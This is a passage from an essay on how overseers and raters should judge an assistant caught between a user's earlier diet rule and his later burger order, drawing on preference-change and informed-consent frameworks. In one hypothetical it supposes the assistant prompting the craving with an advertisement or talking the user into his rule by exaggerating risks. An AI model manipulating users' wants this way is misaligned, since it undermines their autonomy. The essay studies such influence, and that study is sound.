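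An overseer could use the rating form to ask raters which reply a good assistant would give, instead of which reply they prefer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers often confuse judgements about a particular norm with all-things-considered preferences. A rater might find a refusal irritating and still think it was proper.

People already have norms for situations like the burger. Many casinos let gamblers ban themselves for a fixed period, and the staff are then supposed to turn them away however sincerely they ask to come in. The staff don't need to work out what the gambler really wants. A waiter follows the opposite norm and brings the chips a customer orders, even if she heard him swear off chips last week.

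These norms work because a doorman and a waiter have narrow jobs. A restaurant's ordering bot is much like the waiter, and an app that people install to help them stick to a diet is much like the doorman. A general-purpose assistant has something of both roles. It should do what its user asks and also help him keep his resolutions, but on Thursday it can't do both. To decide which norm takes priority, an overseer has to solve the original problem of which of the man's instructions should count.

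A defender can answer that this is why people should negotiate the norms. Users might agree, for example, that an assistant should enforce a rule someone sets for himself only if he chose a fixed period in advance, as with the casinos. A clear norm would let users know what to expect and give raters something to check. But the result would depend on who took part. Restaurants, which have a stake in how assistants handle food orders, would probably argue for making exceptions easy. People who struggle with overeating might want strict enforcement, while others would find it patronising. The agreed policy would cover assistants in general, and this man might reject it on both Sunday and Thursday.

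### Judging how the want arose

The example so far doesn't explain why he wanted a burger on Thursday. He may just have been hungry, or the assistant might have shown him an advertisement for burgers five minutes earlier. On Sunday, the assistant might also have talked him into the rule by exaggerating the dangers of fast food.

Kanwal and Tran want overseers to pay attention to this kind of history. They argue that people have several layers of preferences, from short-term wants through practical goals and long-term commitments to abstract values, all of which change over time. AI systems inevitably take part in those changes. Kanwal and Tran therefore treat alignment as a problem of control, in which developers regulate how AI systems influence what people come to want. Carroll and colleagues' eight objectives mostly differ over whose ratings should count, whereas Kanwal and Tran would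 also assess how a person came to have the wants behind the ratings.

Kanwal and Tran give five criteria for acceptable influence. The table gives one possible way to measure each of them for the burger, and something that measurement could miss.

| The person's values should stay | A possible measurement | What it could miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coherent | Count how often he reverses his own instructions | He would also be consistent if he gave up on his health altogether |
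| Reflectively endorsed | Ask him the next morning whether he is glad he ordered | A full stomach may affect his answer as much as an empty one did |
| Epistemically grounded | Check what he believes about fast food and his health | He may know all the facts and still be torn |
| Bounded against manipulation | Randomly vary what the assistant shows or says, and compare how many people order | It can show that wording matters without showing which wording is fair |
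| Empowering under uncertainty | Count the options that remain open to him | On Sunday he wanted to have one option fewer |

In the last row, the right action depends on how "empowering" is defined. An assistant could empower him by ordering the burger, which preserves his freedom to change his mind, or by refusing, which preserves his ability to make a plan and stick to it.

Even with good measurements, an overseer would still have a choice to make. Suppose a developer tests two ways of responding to users who have banned themselves from fast food. One version gently asks a thousand users whether this order is an exception. The other reminds a different thousand of exactly what they said, then asks the same question. The next morning, the developer asks everyone who ordered whether they regret it.

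| | Gentle question | Reminder first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordered | 700 | 450 |
| Ordered and regretted it | 280 | 135 |
| Ordered and were glad | 420 | 315 |

These invented figures would show that the wording affects what people do, but not which wording is better. The reminder prevents 145 regretted meals, but 105 fewer people get a meal they are glad of. The developer could gather more numbers by asking those who went without, but somebody would still have to decide how bad a regretted burger is compared with a missed one, and whether a reminder is fair information or unwelcome pressure.

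A more general worry is that developers who regulate how people's values develop have to monitor those values and decide where the limits lie. Some users would find this more alarming than a chatbot that simply takes orders. Kanwal and Tran mention a more limited precedent, informed consent in medicine, where bioethicists distinguish autonomous preferences from those caused by coercion or illness.

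A doctor seeking informed consent can check whether a patient understands her treatment and can reason about it, without judging whether she has chosen well. A similar check would catch the advertisement and the exaggerated warning. But if neither happened, the man would probably pass it on both days, since he understood what he was doing on Sunday and understands on Thursday what eating a burger involves. Looking at how his wants arose can rule out some of them, but here both his Sunday want and his Thursday want remain.

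### Who decides about the burger?

An overseer who grades the assistant can separate the questions that have answers from those that require a decision.

| Question | Kind of question | Who can answer it or decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did Sunday's rule cover dinners at home? | Fact | The man, or anyone with a record of the conversation |
| Has the reason for the rule gone? | Fact | The man, perhaps with his doctor |
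| Did the assistant prompt the craving? | Fact | The developer, from its logs and experiments |
| Will he regret the burger? | Fact, though tonight the assistant can only predict it | The man, tomorrow |
| Does tomorrow's regret outweigh tonight's wish? | Choice | The man, but Sunday's answer may differ from Thursday's |
| Can he lift his own rule on the spot? | Choice | The man in advance, if the assistant lets him, and otherwise the developer |
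| How much pressure can the assistant apply? | Choice | The developer, within limits that users, regulators or the wider public may set |

The facts are worth establishing first because they may make the choice unnecessary. If the doctor has ended the diet, for example, there is no conflict left to resolve. If the facts don't settle the question, the overseer can use one of Wang's options for hard choices, such as picking at random or returning the choice to the person. Tossing a coin would not favour either day, though few people would appreciate an assistant doing it.

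It seems best to let the man make as many of these choices as possible, since it is his dinner and his health. The hard part is deciding when to ask him. The assistant could ask on Sunday, while he is making the rule, what it should do if he insists later. He could choose a flat refusal, a twenty-minute wait or a simple reminder. His choice would then be a fact the assistant could check on Thursday.

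This gives the man on Sunday more power than the man on Thursday, who may resent it. One reason to accept this is that people already make such arrangements. A smoker, for instance, may give his cigarettes to a friend and tell him not to return them. An assistant that always gave in when its user insisted would be useless for this purpose. But the friend can also tell when circumstances have changed so much that the orders no longer make sense, and a man making a rule on Sunday can't foresee every such change. For the cases he misses, the assistant will need a default that someone else has chosen.

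Raters need to know what that default is. Suppose the man gave no instructions about exceptions, and one rater passes the assistant for refusing while another fails it. If the developer has decided that users can always lift their own rules, the second rater is correct, and the developer can use that grade to train the assistant. If the developer has decided nothing, the average grade would only reflect the mix of raters the developer hired.
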